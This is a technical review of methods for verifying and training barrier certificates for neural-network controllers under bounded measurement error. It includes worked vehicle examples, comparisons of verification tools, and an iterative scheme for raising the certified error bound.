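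A ReLU or tanh controller π is not a polynomial, but one can replace it with a polynomial p and a proven bound μ on the gap between p and π, then treat the gap as one more bounded unknown. If μ is large, the proof has to cover many commands the network never outputs, and it may fail for that reason alone.

In *Neural Barrier Certificates Synthesis of NN-Controlled Continuous Systems via Counterexample-Guided Learning* (2024), Zhao, Qi and colleagues combine sum-of-squares methods with the counterexample-guided loop. A learner produces a candidate certificate B, and three feasibility tests on linear matrix inequalities replace the SMT solver in checking it. They report that this is more efficient and scales to high-dimensional systems.

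The weakness of these proofs is that convex solvers work with rounded numbers, so an identity like the one above holds only approximately. Peruffo and colleagues used a sum-of-squares tool to search for polynomial certificates for their eight systems and found five candidates. When they checked these with Z3, it confirmed one, refuted one and timed out on three. Leaving some slack in every inequality can absorb the rounding errors, but the errors must be bounded to show that the slack is large enough.

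### Mixed-integer programming and the pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space, and a mixed-integer program can represent it exactly. Let z = ReLU(y), and suppose y is known to lie between l and h, with l < 0 < h. Add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and require

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ h·a, z ≤ y − l(1 − a)

With a = 1, these constraints force z = y, and with a = 0 they force z = 0. If the plant is linear and both π and B are ReLU networks, the stepwise query can be written exactly as a mixed-integer linear program. With k undecided ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of zeros and ones. The solver can usually discard most of them in large groups, but the worst case is still exponential in k.

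*Verifying Neural Network Controlled Systems Using Neural Networks* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces NetBC, a tool that uses mixed-integer programming for continuous-time systems, where the condition includes the gradient of B. Ren and colleagues describe the method as enclosing the possible rates of change of B in a larger set and checking that set. They object that it treats the derivative of a ReLU as a step function, although a ReLU has no derivative at zero.

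*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023) gives a two-variable example in which the kinks matter. With the sign used here, B = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1. The input u changes only x₁, while x₂ changes at the rate 5x₂ − x₁. Wherever B has a gradient, some input keeps B from rising, but near the corner (0, 1) that input must be about −5 or lower on one side and about 5 or higher on the other. At the corner itself, x₂ grows at rate 5 whatever u is, so the system leaves the set B ≤ 0. A check that skips the kinks would still accept this B. The stepwise condition avoids the problem because it contains no derivative.

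Ren and colleagues prove an exact condition for ReLU certificates in continuous time. On every linear piece that the boundary B = 0 properly crosses, B must not increase along the system's motion at any boundary state, including those on the piece's edges. Their algorithm finds the first such piece by repeatedly halving a line segment between an initial state and an unsafe state, then follows the boundary through neighbouring pieces. It tests each piece with an optimiser, which can produce a definite counterexample. For nonlinear plants, it runs dReal if the optimiser finds no counterexample.

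The check's running time, presumably in seconds, rose steeply with the number of state variables and neurons. With two state variables and one hidden layer of 32 neurons, it was about 4. With four variables, widening the hidden layer from 16 to 48 neurons raised it from about 10 to nearly 10,000. With six variables and only 20 neurons, it was about 20,000. These plants had no separate neural controller, which would add its own kinks.

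### Bound propagation

Bound propagation takes a whole box of inputs and computes limits that the network's outputs cannot exceed, without following the pieces one by one. The simplest version passes intervals through the network layer by layer.

Take positions x between 0.3 and 0.4 metres, with errors of up to 0.25. The reading y = x + e then lies between 0.05 and 0.65. The vehicle's controller computes 0.7·ReLU(−y) − 0.7·ReLU(y), and its two ReLUs behave as follows:

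| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| −y | −0.65 | −0.05 |
| ReLU(−y) | 0 | 0 |
| y | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| ReLU(y) | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| command u | −0.455 | −0.035 |

These limits on u are exact. The next position is 1.2x + u, and adding the intervals puts it between −0.095 and 0.445. But this position equals 0.5x − 0.7e, which stays between −0.025 and 0.375. The interval calculation gives a wider range because it combines the largest x with the command for the smallest x, and these can't occur together.

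This looseness can reject a valid certificate. For B(x) = |x| − c and λ = 0.5, the box passes if 0.445 − c ≤ 0.5(0.3 − c), which requires c ≥ 0.59, although the true requirement is only c ≥ 0.35.

Smaller boxes give tighter limits. For a box of width w, the requirement becomes c ≥ 0.35 + 2.4w, so a certificate with c = 0.4 passes once w is at most 1/48 of a metre. Covering the positions from −1 to 1 then takes 96 boxes. With c = 0.35, no amount of splitting is enough, because the true condition holds with no slack. The margins in the training loss therefore also help with verification, since doubling the slack doubles the allowed box width.

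Linear bound propagation gives tighter bounds because it bounds each neuron by linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. Throughout the box above, one ReLU is off and the other passes its input through unchanged, so the linear bounds are exact. The next position is 0.5x − 0.7e, and the terms in x cancel in the step condition, as they did in the calculation by hand. The box passes with c = 0.35 without being split.

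The method loses accuracy only where the input y to a ReLU can be either negative or positive. If y ranges from l < 0 to h > 0, the best linear upper bound on ReLU(y) is the line through (l, 0) and (h, h). For positions between 0 and 0.1, the reading y ranges from −0.25 to 0.35, and the line's value at y = 0 is 0.146, while the ReLU's is zero. Splitting the box gradually removes the gap between the bound and the ReLU.

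The continuous-time condition multiplies the gradient of B by the plant's velocity, so Vertovec and colleagues extended linear bounds to the gradient and to products. If p ≥ p₀ and q ≥ q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, so pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀, where the right side is linear in p and q. Similar inequalities bound the product from above. Vertovec and colleagues approximate the plant by a linear function with a proven bound on the error.

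Their program divides the state space into simplices, the counterparts of triangles in higher dimensions, and computes the limits for each. If the limits prove the condition, the program is done with that simplex. If they show a violation, B is not a certificate. Otherwise the program cuts the simplex across its longest edge and checks both halves. It cuts most often where B or its condition is close to zero.

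This method took 1.66 seconds on the certificate that took dReal 635 seconds. It took 145 seconds on a certificate with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, on which dReal timed out. These runs used a modest graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The hardest case had only two layers of 64 neurons but needed about three million simplices and 36 minutes, so the number of neurons alone doesn't predict the running time.

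These experiments verified certificates for systems without a neural controller. The method could include one, because the same propagation gives linear bounds when the plant's equations contain a network. Each layer of the controller would loosen the bounds somewhat before they reach B.

### Adding measurement error to the query

With measurement error, a counterexample to the step condition consists of a safe state x and an error e of size at most ε such that B(f(x, π(x + e))) > λB(x). The direct approach makes e an extra variable. This increases the search space from n to 2n dimensions if each of the n coordinates has its own error, and by less if some coordinates are exact or a single sensor fault affects several of them. The search space for the conditions on initial and unsafe states still has n dimensions.

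How much computation the extra error variables add depends on the verifier. The increase can be very large for a method that splits its input space into boxes. If three state variables need 96 intervals each, there are about 885,000 boxes, and if the three error variables need the same splitting, the total rises to nearly 800 billion. The increase is smaller with sums of squares. For a polynomial of degree 4, going from six variables to twelve enlarges the solver's matrix from 28 rows to 91.

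Measurement error adds n continuous variables to a mixed-integer program but no new ReLUs, because the reading still passes through the controller only once. However, the error also widens the range of inputs to the controller, which leaves more ReLUs undecided. For positions between 0.1 and 0.2, both ReLUs in the vehicle's controller are decided when the measurement is perfect, but with errors of up to 0.25 the reading can have either sign.

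The alternative keeps the search in n dimensions. It widens each box of states by ε on every side, propagates bounds through the controller, and checks the step condition for every command within the resulting limits. The bounds in the interval table above were computed this way. They were loose because the box of states was wide, and splitting the box tightened them.

If the controller gives several commands, bounding each one separately introduces another kind of looseness, which splitting the states can't remove. Suppose the vehicle has two steering units with commands −1.2y and 0.5y, which add up to −0.7y. At x = 0.3, the reading lies between 0.05 and 0.55, so the first command is at most −0.06 and the second at most 0.275. Adding these separate bounds allows a total command of 0.215 and a next position of 0.575, although the vehicle can't get beyond 0.325. At this position, the certificate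 |x| − c would then need c ≥ 0.85 instead of 0.35. Splitting the states can't help here because the box of states is already a single point. The remedy is to split the errors as well, or to keep both commands as linear functions of e so that their effects can cancel.

It is probably best to begin with the n-dimensional check, which takes little computation, and to split the errors only in boxes that fail. This saves computation, which matters even more if the check must be rerun for each new error bound.

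### When a check ends without an answer

A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample, or neither. Inconclusive results are common in larger problems and easy to misread. Bounds that are too loose, a δ-sat answer and a timeout all leave open whether B is a certificate.

This happened often when Ren and colleagues tested their 24 candidates with the 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues. That method confirmed five, assuming that its optimiser had found the true optimum each time. On the other 19 it either gave no verdict or ran out of memory, but Ren and colleagues proved 12 of them valid.

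More computing time is of limited help because the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Halving the width of every box doubles the number of boxes in one dimension, but multiplies it by 64 in six dimensions and by 4,096 in twelve. Adaptive splitting avoids much of this growth where the condition holds easily, but not near the boundary of the certified set.

A timeout also gives the learner no counterexample to train on. When the third condition timed out, Peruffo and colleagues' program searched for violations in a belt around B = 0 instead of exactly on it. This search is easier, but the points it returns may not violate any actual condition. Training on them still pushes the next candidate away from borderline values. Another option is to raise the margins in the loss and retrain, which gives the verifier more slack. Larger margins won't help if B has too few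 neurons or if no certificate exists for the given error bound, and repeated timeouts are not enough to tell which is the cause.

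## Certificates built for one fixed error bound

Most methods that allow for measurement error take the error bound ε as given and build a single certificate for it. Some use the bound to correct a system's inputs while it runs. Others use it before deployment, to train and check a certificate for a fixed network.

### Correcting a safety filter

A safety filter, which overrides a network's unsafe commands, can evaluate the barrier inequality only at the measured state, but the inequality must hold at the true state. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) adds correction terms to compensate for the difference.

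They work in continuous time, with plants whose velocity depends linearly on the input u. The rate at which B changes is then F(x) + G(x)·u, where F(x) is the rate without any input and G(x) is the effect of each unit of input. With perfect measurements, the filter looks for an input with

F(x) + G(x)·u ≤ −γB(x)

for some fixed γ > 0. B may then rise inside the certified set, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero.

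Now suppose the filter has only a reading y, at most ε away from x. Dean and colleagues require

F(y) + G(y)·u + ε(L_F + γL_B + L_G‖u‖) ≤ −γB(y)

where L_F, L_B and L_G are Lipschitz constants of F, B and G, and ‖u‖ is the size of the input. A function B for which such an input always exists is a measurement-robust control barrier function. The proof compares the two states term by term. Between y and x, F changes by at most L_F·ε, γB by at most γL_B·ε, and G·u by at most L_G‖u‖·ε. The correction covers the sum of these changes, so the original inequality holds at the true state.

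The correction is proportional to ε, and its last term also grows with the input. A unit of input can lower the left side by at most ‖G(y)‖, but it adds εL_G to the correction. If εL_G exceeds ‖G(y)‖, any nonzero input raises the left side, so the plant has to be safe at that reading with no input.

A continuous-time version of the vehicle shows why. Let its distance x from the middle change at the rate 0.2x + u, and let B(x) = x² − 0.25, so that the certified set extends half a metre to each side. Then G(x) = 2x and L_G = 2, so steering helps only when |y| is greater than ε. If the reading is within ε of the middle, the vehicle may be on either side, so steering either way may be wrong.

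The correction can also be far too cautious. With γ = 1 and Lipschitz constants that hold within 1 metre of the middle, the corrected inequality has a solution at every reading only for ε up to about 0.086. But the simple rule u = −1.4y satisfies the original inequality for much larger errors. Its left side minus its right side is

1.4x² − 2.8xy − 0.25 = 1.4(x − y)² − 1.4y² − 0.25

which is at most 1.4ε² − 0.25, and this is negative or zero for ε up to about 0.42. The Lipschitz version loses a factor of five because it assumes that F, G and B all change in the worst direction at once.

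The ‖u‖ term makes finding the nearest allowed input a second-order cone program, a convex problem that solvers can handle while the system runs. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often let the filter violate the inequality at a penalty, so that it always returns an answer. The guarantee does not hold whenever the filter violates the inequality.

They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. In one test, they subtracted 0.2 from every measurement of the pitch angle. Starting from the same state, the Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside it with the corrected one. In another test, a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated position and pitch, and again only the corrected filter kept the Segway in the safe set.

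These runs are weaker evidence than they look. The largest estimation error in the corrected camera run was 0.201, above the filter's bound of 0.2, so the theorem didn't strictly cover it. The Lipschitz constants may also be too low, because they were computed from slopes between neighbouring grid points, which can miss the steepest part of a function.

### When a safe input still exists

Dean and colleagues allow inputs of any size, but motors and brakes have limits. Suppose the input can have size at most s. Inserting the most effective input of that size into the corrected inequality shows that a safe input exists at reading y if

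ε ≤ (s‖G(y)‖ − F(y) − γB(y)) / (L_F + γL_B + sL_G)

A stronger actuator raises this limit, but never beyond ‖G(y)‖/L_G unless the plant is safe there without any input.

In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) look for sets in which safe inputs exist. They start from a backup controller that can keep the system in some small set. They then add every state from which this controller would bring the system into the small set within a fixed time while keeping it in the safe region. With perfect measurements, the backup controller supplies a safe input at each of these states. The filter imposes the corrected inequality at a finite number of points along the predicted path, with a margin for the moments in between.

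With measurement errors, the backup controller may act on the wrong state, so its existence no longer guarantees that some input satisfies the corrected inequalities. Cosner and colleagues therefore require in their definition that such an input exist at every state in the set, and anyone using the method has to check this. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) proves that a safe controller exists under input limits and estimation error. It shrinks the set by an error allowance that varies along the predicted path. If the estimated state lies in the smaller set, the true state lies in the original one.

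Cosner and colleagues simulated a Segway whose measured position was 0.4 metres short of the true one. With a target speed of 1 metre per second, the Segway left the safe set after 3 seconds under the uncorrected filter but stayed inside it under the corrected one. They also tested a real Segway with an onboard stereo camera, and they describe this as the first experimental demonstration of measurement-robust control barrier functions.

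The input may also have no direct effect on the rate of B. A car's brakes change its speed at once but its position only later, so for a limit on position, G is zero everywhere and the inequality contains no u. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, handle this by building a chain of functions. Each new function is the previous function's rate of change plus a positive multiple of the previous function, and the chain ends when the input appears. If the system starts where all the functions are at or below zero, keeping the last one at or below zero keeps the others there too.

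Suppose a car is r metres from a limit and moves towards it at speed v, and let u be its acceleration. Start with B = −r, whose rate is v. With both multiples equal to 1, the next function is v − r. Its rate is u + v, so the filter requires u + v ≤ −(v − r), or

u ≤ r − 2v

Dean and colleagues' correction carries over, because the inequality is again linear in u. If r can be wrong by ε_r and v by ε_v, the filter requires u ≤ r − 2v − ε_r − 2ε_v. With readings of 0.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second, and brakes that manage at most 1 metre per second squared, a safe input exists only if

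ε_r + 2ε_v ≤ 0.5

The car can therefore tolerate a position error of half a metre if its speed reading is exact, or a speed error of 0.25 metres per second if its position reading is exact. Speed errors count double here because v enters the inequality at both links of the chain. Smaller multiples reduce the corrections but also make the car slow down earlier. Xiao and Belta likewise adjust these functions when the barrier inequality conflicts with the limits on the input.

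### Training a certificate to tolerate a displaced next state

Without a filter, the certificate has to allow for errors. *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, by Wang, Wu and Singh, trains such certificates together with their controllers, but for errors that displace the next state instead of the measurement.

Their task combines safety with reaching a goal. Conditions 1 and 2 stay the same, but from every state outside the goal with B(x) ≤ 0, B must fall by at least a fixed amount η at each step. The robust version requires this fall at every state z to which a displacement could carry the system:

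B(z) ≤ B(x) − η for every z within d of f(x, π(x))

B can't fall forever if it has a lowest value, so the system must reach the goal. The system stays safe until then, but the certificate doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

Wang and colleagues compare three ways of training for this condition. Adversarial training searches for the worst displacement at each sampled state by following the gradient of B uphill, and penalises B if it doesn't fall by η there. The search may not find the true worst case. The neighbourhood method avoids the search by adding L_B·d to the value of B at the undisplaced next state, which covers every displacement at the sampled states.

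Global Lipschitz regularisation keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty when the product of the layer norms of B exceeds a chosen limit. If B falls by at least η with no displacement, it still falls whenever the displacement d is below η/L_B, so for a given η, a smaller L_B allows a larger displacement. The limit was chosen by searching for the smallest one that training could meet. In one series of docking runs, training succeeded with a limit of 1 but didn't converge within 12 hours with a limit of 0.8.

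The pendulum has to get close to upright without falling. In the docking task, a spacecraft has to approach another without drifting too far away or moving too fast. The displacement may change every coordinate by up to d. Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, found the largest d at which each finished certificate still met the robust conditions.

Wang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 starts per model, with displacements chosen to push B up as far as possible. These are the results for the pendulum:

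| Training | Certified d, main run | Certified d, mean of five runs | Success at 0.005 | Success at 0.008 | Success at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0015 | 0.0042 | 72% | 41% | 39% |
| Adversarial | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Neighbourhood | 0.0033 | 0.0062 | 78% | 68% | 69% |
| Global Lipschitz | 0.0084 | 0.0072 | 100% | 100% | 70% |

And these are the results for docking:

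| Training | Certified d, main run | Certified d, mean of five runs | Success at 0.01 | Success at 0.03 | Success at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0094 | 0.0086 | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| Adversarial | 0.0131 | 0.0124 | 100% | 51% | 17% |
| Neighbourhood | 0.0156 | 0.0154 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Global Lipschitz | 0.0172 | 0.0163 | 100% | 100% | 83% |

A run counts as a success if it reaches the goal within 200 steps without becoming unsafe, so a failure isn't always an accident.

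Robust training clearly helps, but the gain is smaller than the pendulum's main run suggests. In that run, the certified tolerance rises more than fivefold, from 0.0015 to 0.0084. In the five-run means, no method doubles ordinary training's tolerance, mostly because ordinary training did much better than in the main run.

Adversarial training works well on the pendulum for displacements of the sizes used in training and slightly larger ones. In docking, it does worse than ordinary training at displacements of 0.05. Random displacements of up to 0.05 caused no failures with any method in either task, so a test with random errors would have shown no difference between the methods.

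The Lipschitz argument alone would have certified a much smaller tolerance. For the pendulum, the limit on the product was 3 and η was 0.005. Measuring displacements by their largest coordinate multiplies the Lipschitz bound by √2, so the argument gives a tolerance of about 0.0012. Marabou proved a tolerance about seven times as large. The Lipschitz argument also has a gap. Wang and colleagues assign a fixed positive value to B on all unsafe states, so B jumps at the edge of the unsafe set, and the network's Lipschitz constant doesn't limit this jump. The direct check's results are more reliable because they don't depend on the Lipschitz argument.

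### From next-state tolerance to measurement tolerance

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates don't cover errors in observations. But a tolerance for displaced next states also gives one for measurement errors. The Lipschitz constants of the plant and the network limit the resulting shift of the next state to L_f·L_π·ε, as before. If that is at most d, the system lands within d of its error-free next state, where the robust condition already holds. A certificate with next-state tolerance d therefore covers every measurement error up to

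ε = d / (L_f · L_π)

For the stepwise vehicle, this gives the same limit as the direct calculation. With λ = 0.5 and c = 0.35, a displacement d of the next position is harmless if 0.5|x| + d − c ≤ 0.5|x| − 0.5c, so d can be up to 0.175. Since L_f = 1 and L_π = 0.7, ε can be up to 0.175 / (1 × 0.7) = 0.25.

The conversion can greatly raise or lower the tolerance. One unit of torque changes the pendulum's angular velocity by 8 in one step, so L_f = 8. Wang and colleagues don't report L_π for their controllers. If it were 1, a tolerance of 0.0084 would cover measurement errors of only about 0.001, or 0.06 degrees in the angle. In docking, one newton of thrust changes the 12-kilogram spacecraft's velocity by about 0.083 metres per second in one step. With L_π = 1, the docking tolerance of 0.0172 would cover measurement errors of about 0.2, or 20 centimetres in position. Heavy, slow machines therefore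 tolerate much larger measurement errors than light, strongly driven ones with the same L_π.

If the plant is also subject to disturbances of size w, the tolerance d must cover both effects, so the requirement becomes L_f·L_π·ε + w ≤ d.

### A certificate for the estimated state

Jahanshahi and Zamani (2023), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Safety Controllers for Partially-Observable Systems with Unknown Models*, assume much less about the system. They have no equations for the plant or for the estimator that computes its state from partial measurements. They assume only that the estimate is always within ε of the true state and that they can run the estimator and observe its output.

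Their certificate applies to the estimated state. They enlarge the unsafe set by ε on every side and prove that the estimate never enters the enlarged set. The true state then can't be in the original unsafe set, because that would put the estimate in the enlarged one. If the vehicle's estimated position can be wrong by 0.25 metres, the estimate has to stay less than 0.75 metres from the middle. The estimate also has to start in the initial set. This approach fails once the enlarged unsafe set reaches the initial set, which happens for the vehicle at ε = 0.8.

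The step condition requires that, for every estimate and every possible measurement, some input from a finite list keeps B from rising at the next estimate. The error bound doesn't appear in this condition. Jahanshahi and Zamani test the condition on samples. For a van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two state variables, they used 900 estimates, 30 measurements and 96 inputs, or about 2.6 million combinations. An optimiser then found a polynomial B that met all conditions at the samples with a margin of at least 0.0936.

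To extend this to all other estimates and measurements, they used Lipschitz constants. Every estimate is within 0.0667 of a sampled one and every measurement within 0.2, so the conditions can change by at most

1.009 · 0.0667 + 0.0897 · 0.2 ≈ 0.085

which is less than 0.0936. The system also stayed safe in 10 simulated runs of 500 steps each.

Jahanshahi and Zamani say the guarantee holds with 100% confidence, but its premises are less certain. They estimated the Lipschitz constants from data, and the argument would fail if the true value of the first constant were more than about 12% above their estimate. Their error bound of 0.134 also came from data, although the theorem treats it as known. Without a model of the plant or the estimator, they probably could not have proved the constants or the bound.

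### Bounding the probability of failure

The certificates described so far rule out failure for every error up to ε. If a search finds no such certificate, the system may still be safe most of the time. Zhi and colleagues therefore search for a worst-case certificate first, and consider probabilistic safety only if that search fails.

They first look for a guarantee over unlimited time. The certificate is like the one for a limited number of steps, except that B must not rise on average at all (k = 0). The probability of staying safe forever is then at least 1 − B(x₀). This follows from Ville's inequality, which limits how likely a nonnegative quantity is ever to reach 1 if it doesn't rise on average. If the bound is too low to be useful, they use the guarantee for a limited number of steps instead.

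Many valid certificates give useless bounds, such as a lower bound of zero. To avoid this, Zhi and colleagues simulate runs from the initial states and add a loss term that pulls the bound towards the observed frequency of safe runs. A verifier still checks the trained certificate, so the simulations can't produce a false guarantee. The extra term improved the lower bounds by 47.5% on average. Training and checking took about 22 minutes per certificate.

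These certificates replace the error bound with an assumption about the distribution of errors. Zhi and colleagues' experiments use independent errors spread evenly between −r and r. When r = 0.8 and the vehicle starts at 0.2, the certificate B(x) = x² gives at least a 65% probability that the vehicle stays safe for three steps. A constant sensor error of −0.8 is within the same range, but it always makes the vehicle unsafe at the third step. A probability certificate for random noise therefore doesn't protect against drift, even when the drift is no larger than the noise.

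Zhi and colleagues also state an exponential bound for limited time, which they found tighter than the linear one over long runs. As printed, the theorem can't be right in general. For the vehicle with r = 0.8, B(x) = x² meets the theorem's conditions, and the resulting bound gives a probability of at least 86% of staying safe for any number of steps. But from any safe position, five errors in a row close to −0.8 carry the vehicle past 1 metre, and over unlimited time such a streak is certain to occur. The linear bound doesn't have this problem, because it falls as the number of steps grows.

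### The case for and against fixing a bound

Every method requires engineers to choose ε, or a distribution of errors, before they have a certificate. If they guess too low, the certificate doesn't cover larger errors. For example, the vehicle's certificate with c = 0.35 covers errors up to 0.25. With a constant error of 0.3 in the wrong direction, the vehicle drifts towards 0.42 metres from the middle. That position is still safe, but it is outside the certified set, so the certificate no longer proves that the vehicle is safe.

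If the assumed error bound is too high, a certificate may not exist. The vehicle's controller has none for a bound of 0.75, even if the sensor's actual error never exceeds 0.25. When a certificate does exist, a high bound can still be a drawback, because a filter that allows for larger errors brakes earlier and overrides the network more often.

There is still a good case for using one fixed bound. Engineers do a single proof before deployment, and the system then runs without further checks. It doesn't have to detect when the error has grown, which is difficult because it has no access to the true state.

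The assumption is also easy to state and test. A technician can check whether a sensor is accurate to within 0.25 metres without understanding the network or the certificate. The sensor and controller teams can work separately once they agree on ε as the specification. If someone later fits a more accurate sensor, the proof remains valid. For devices with a specified and tested accuracy, such as the encoders that measure joint angles in a robot arm, a fixed bound is probably the best approach, provided that ε includes some allowance for wear.

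A fixed bound can also guide sensor design. Dean and colleagues calculate how large an error the filter can tolerate at each state, then use this to derive how many training images a vision model needs near that state. Engineers can then collect more images where the tolerance is small.

A fixed error bound is hardest to justify for learned perception, which usually has no specified accuracy. The same bound has to cover both clear weather and fog, and a bound estimated from test data covers only conditions like those in the test. Even in Dean and colleagues' simulation, the error slightly exceeded the bound.

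The guarantee also holds only if the error never exceeds the bound. A certificate for a bound of 0.25 gives no guarantee for a sensor that is occasionally wrong by 0.26, even though the vehicle will behave almost the same.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) adds a robustifying term to the control barrier condition and constructs a controller without choosing an error bound in advance or knowing how large the error is. The size of the error still limits what any controller can achieve. If the stepwise vehicle's sensor can be wrong by a full metre, it can read zero at every safe position. Two vehicles that start a few centimetres apart and receive only zeros then get identical steering commands, and the gap between them grows by a fifth at each step until at least one is unsafe.

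Finally, the engineers can't learn from a timeout how far to lower the bound. They have to pick another value and start again, and Wang and colleagues allow up to 12 hours for each attempt.

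## Raising the error bound step by step, compared with fixing it in advance

Engineers who don't know a sensor's error bound can start with a small ε, for which a certificate is easy to find, and raise ε until they can no longer repair the certificate. *Iteratively Synthesizing ε-Robust Barrier Certificates for Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds robust certificates iteratively, as its title indicates. Public records of the paper include no abstract or results, so the loop below is derived from the ε-robust conditions and may differ from the paper's algorithm.

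Other iterative methods enlarge a set of states instead of the error bound. In *An Iterative Scheme of Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Systems*, a learner trains a neural controller, and a verifier computes the largest set of initial states from which it can prove the controller safe. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) fixes the limit on disturbances and enlarges the set of states on which its certificate holds. Its certificates also limit how strongly disturbances affect performance.

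### The loop

The controller π stays fixed throughout. The program stores the last certificate B that passed verification, the bound ε for which it passed, and a step size s.

1. Start with a certificate for a small ε, for instance an ordinary one with ε = 0.
2. Find the largest bound at which B still passes, and set ε to that value.
3. Take ε + s as the new target, and search for counterexamples: pairs (x, e) with |e| ≤ ε + s that break the step condition.
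4. Add them to the training samples and retrain B from its current weights.
5. Verify all three conditions at ε + s. If B passes, store it and return to step 2. If the verifier finds another counterexample, return to step 4.
6. If the repair runs out of time, restore the last certificate and try a smaller s. Stop once s is below a chosen tolerance.

Steps 4 and 5 are the usual learner-verifier loop for a single value of ε. The other steps form an outer loop.

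Once the program has found its first certificate, engineers can stop it at any time and still have a valid one. The induction proof shows that no sequence of measurement errors up to the certified bound ε can make the system unsafe, so ε is a lower bound on the largest tolerable error ε*.

This holds even if the retraining is crude, because the guarantee comes only from the last check that B passed. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) separates training from proof in the same way for certificates of stability and performance. If certification fails, the method adds the size of the violation to the loss and retrains. The paper calls this a heuristic, but shows that the final guarantee doesn't depend on the optimiser.

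The lower bound applies only to the controller in the loop. If the program also adjusts π during a repair, ε* changes, and the earlier certificates no longer apply. Junnarkar and colleagues normally train the controller and certificate together but note that their algorithm also works with the controller's weights fixed.

### Measuring how much error a certificate tolerates

If a fixed B passes at one bound, it also passes at every smaller bound. Step 2 can therefore use bisection, which checks the middle of an interval and keeps the half that contains the largest passing bound. In *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, Wang and colleagues measure tolerance for displaced next states this way. They halve the interval until it is narrower than 0.0001 and report its lower end, where the proof succeeded. An initial interval from 0 to 0.05 requires nine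 checks.

Some of these checks don't need a verifier, because a single violation shows that a bound is too high. A gradient search often finds one quickly. Junnarkar and colleagues combine such a search with α,β-CROWN, a verifier that uses bound propagation and splits the input space where the bounds are too loose. The verifier needs to run only when the search finds nothing.

Mixed-integer programming can avoid bisection. The solver can minimise |e| over all pairs (x, e) that break the condition, instead of checking whether any error up to a given bound breaks it. For the vehicle with next position 0.5x − 0.7e, certificate B(x) = |x| − c and λ = 0.5, an error can break the condition only if 0.7|e| > 0.5c. The limit on |e| is therefore c/1.4, which is 0.25 for c = 0.35.

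Timeouts complicate bisection because they don't show that a bound is too high. A verifier may time out at 0.21 but succeed at 0.22 because it splits the space differently. The proof at 0.22 also covers 0.21, so trying a slightly larger bound after a timeout can be worthwhile.

### A run on the vehicle

The vehicle starts within 0.2 metres of the middle of its lane, and positions 1 metre or more away are unsafe. The first certificate has c = 0.35 and tolerates errors up to 0.25. With s = 0.05, the first target is 0.30.

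The certificate fails at this target. At x = 0.35, an error of −0.30 moves the vehicle to 0.175 + 0.21 = 0.385. B is then 0.035, but the step condition allows at most 0.5 · B(0.35) = 0. During retraining, the penalty for this pair is 0.21 − 0.5c, which reaches zero at c = 0.42. The new certificate passes at 0.30, so one counterexample is enough to repair the certificate.

Retraining on a less extreme counterexample would not have been enough. The pair x = 0.35 and e = −0.27 also breaks the condition, because it moves the vehicle to 0.364. Its penalty, 0.189 − 0.5c, reaches zero at c = 0.378, but the certificate with that value of c tolerates errors only up to 0.27. The verifier may return any violation, so it helps to move e along the gradient to the worst allowed error before retraining.

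Suppose the program doubles s after each success. Once a target has failed, it tries the midpoint between the highest certified bound and the lowest failed target. The run is then as follows, with the last midpoint rounded from 0.725 to 0.72:

| Target bound | c needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.42 | repaired |
| 0.40 | 0.56 | repaired |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | repaired |
| 1.00 | 1.40 | no solution |
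| 0.80 | 1.12 | no solution |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | repaired |
| 0.75 | 1.05 | no solution |
| 0.72 | 1.008 | no solution |

The failed targets have no solution because c must be below 1 for B to be positive at the unsafe position 1. The program ends with c = 0.98 and a certified bound of 0.70, slightly below the true limit ε* = 5/7 ≈ 0.714. With a constant step of 0.05, it would need nine repairs instead of four to reach 0.70, but it would avoid the failed attempts at 1.00 and 0.80.

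### Choosing the step size

A small step s keeps the violations small. For any pair (x, e) with |e| ≤ ε + s, shrinking e by at most s brings its size to at most ε, where the step condition holds. Restoring the original error changes B at the next state by at most L_B · L_f · L_π · s, the Lipschitz margin for an error of size s, so the violation can't be larger than this. For the vehicle, this bound is 0.7 · 0.05 = 0.035, which is exactly the violation at x = 0.35.

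This limit also leads to a repair without any training. Suppose the step condition fails by at most v at the new target:

B(f(x, π(x + e))) ≤ λB(x) + v

Subtracting a constant k from B everywhere lowers the left side by k but lowers λB(x) by only λk, so the condition gains (1 − λ)k of slack. If λ is below 1, choosing k = v/(1 − λ) removes a violation of size v. For the vehicle, k = 0.035/0.5 = 0.07, which raises c from 0.35 to 0.42, just as retraining did.

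Subtracting k can't break the condition on initial states, but k must stay below the smallest value of B on the unsafe set. For the vehicle with c = 0.35, that minimum is 0.65. The shift therefore works for any step below 0.5 · 0.65/0.7, or about 0.464, so a single step could raise ε from 0.25 to just below 5/7.

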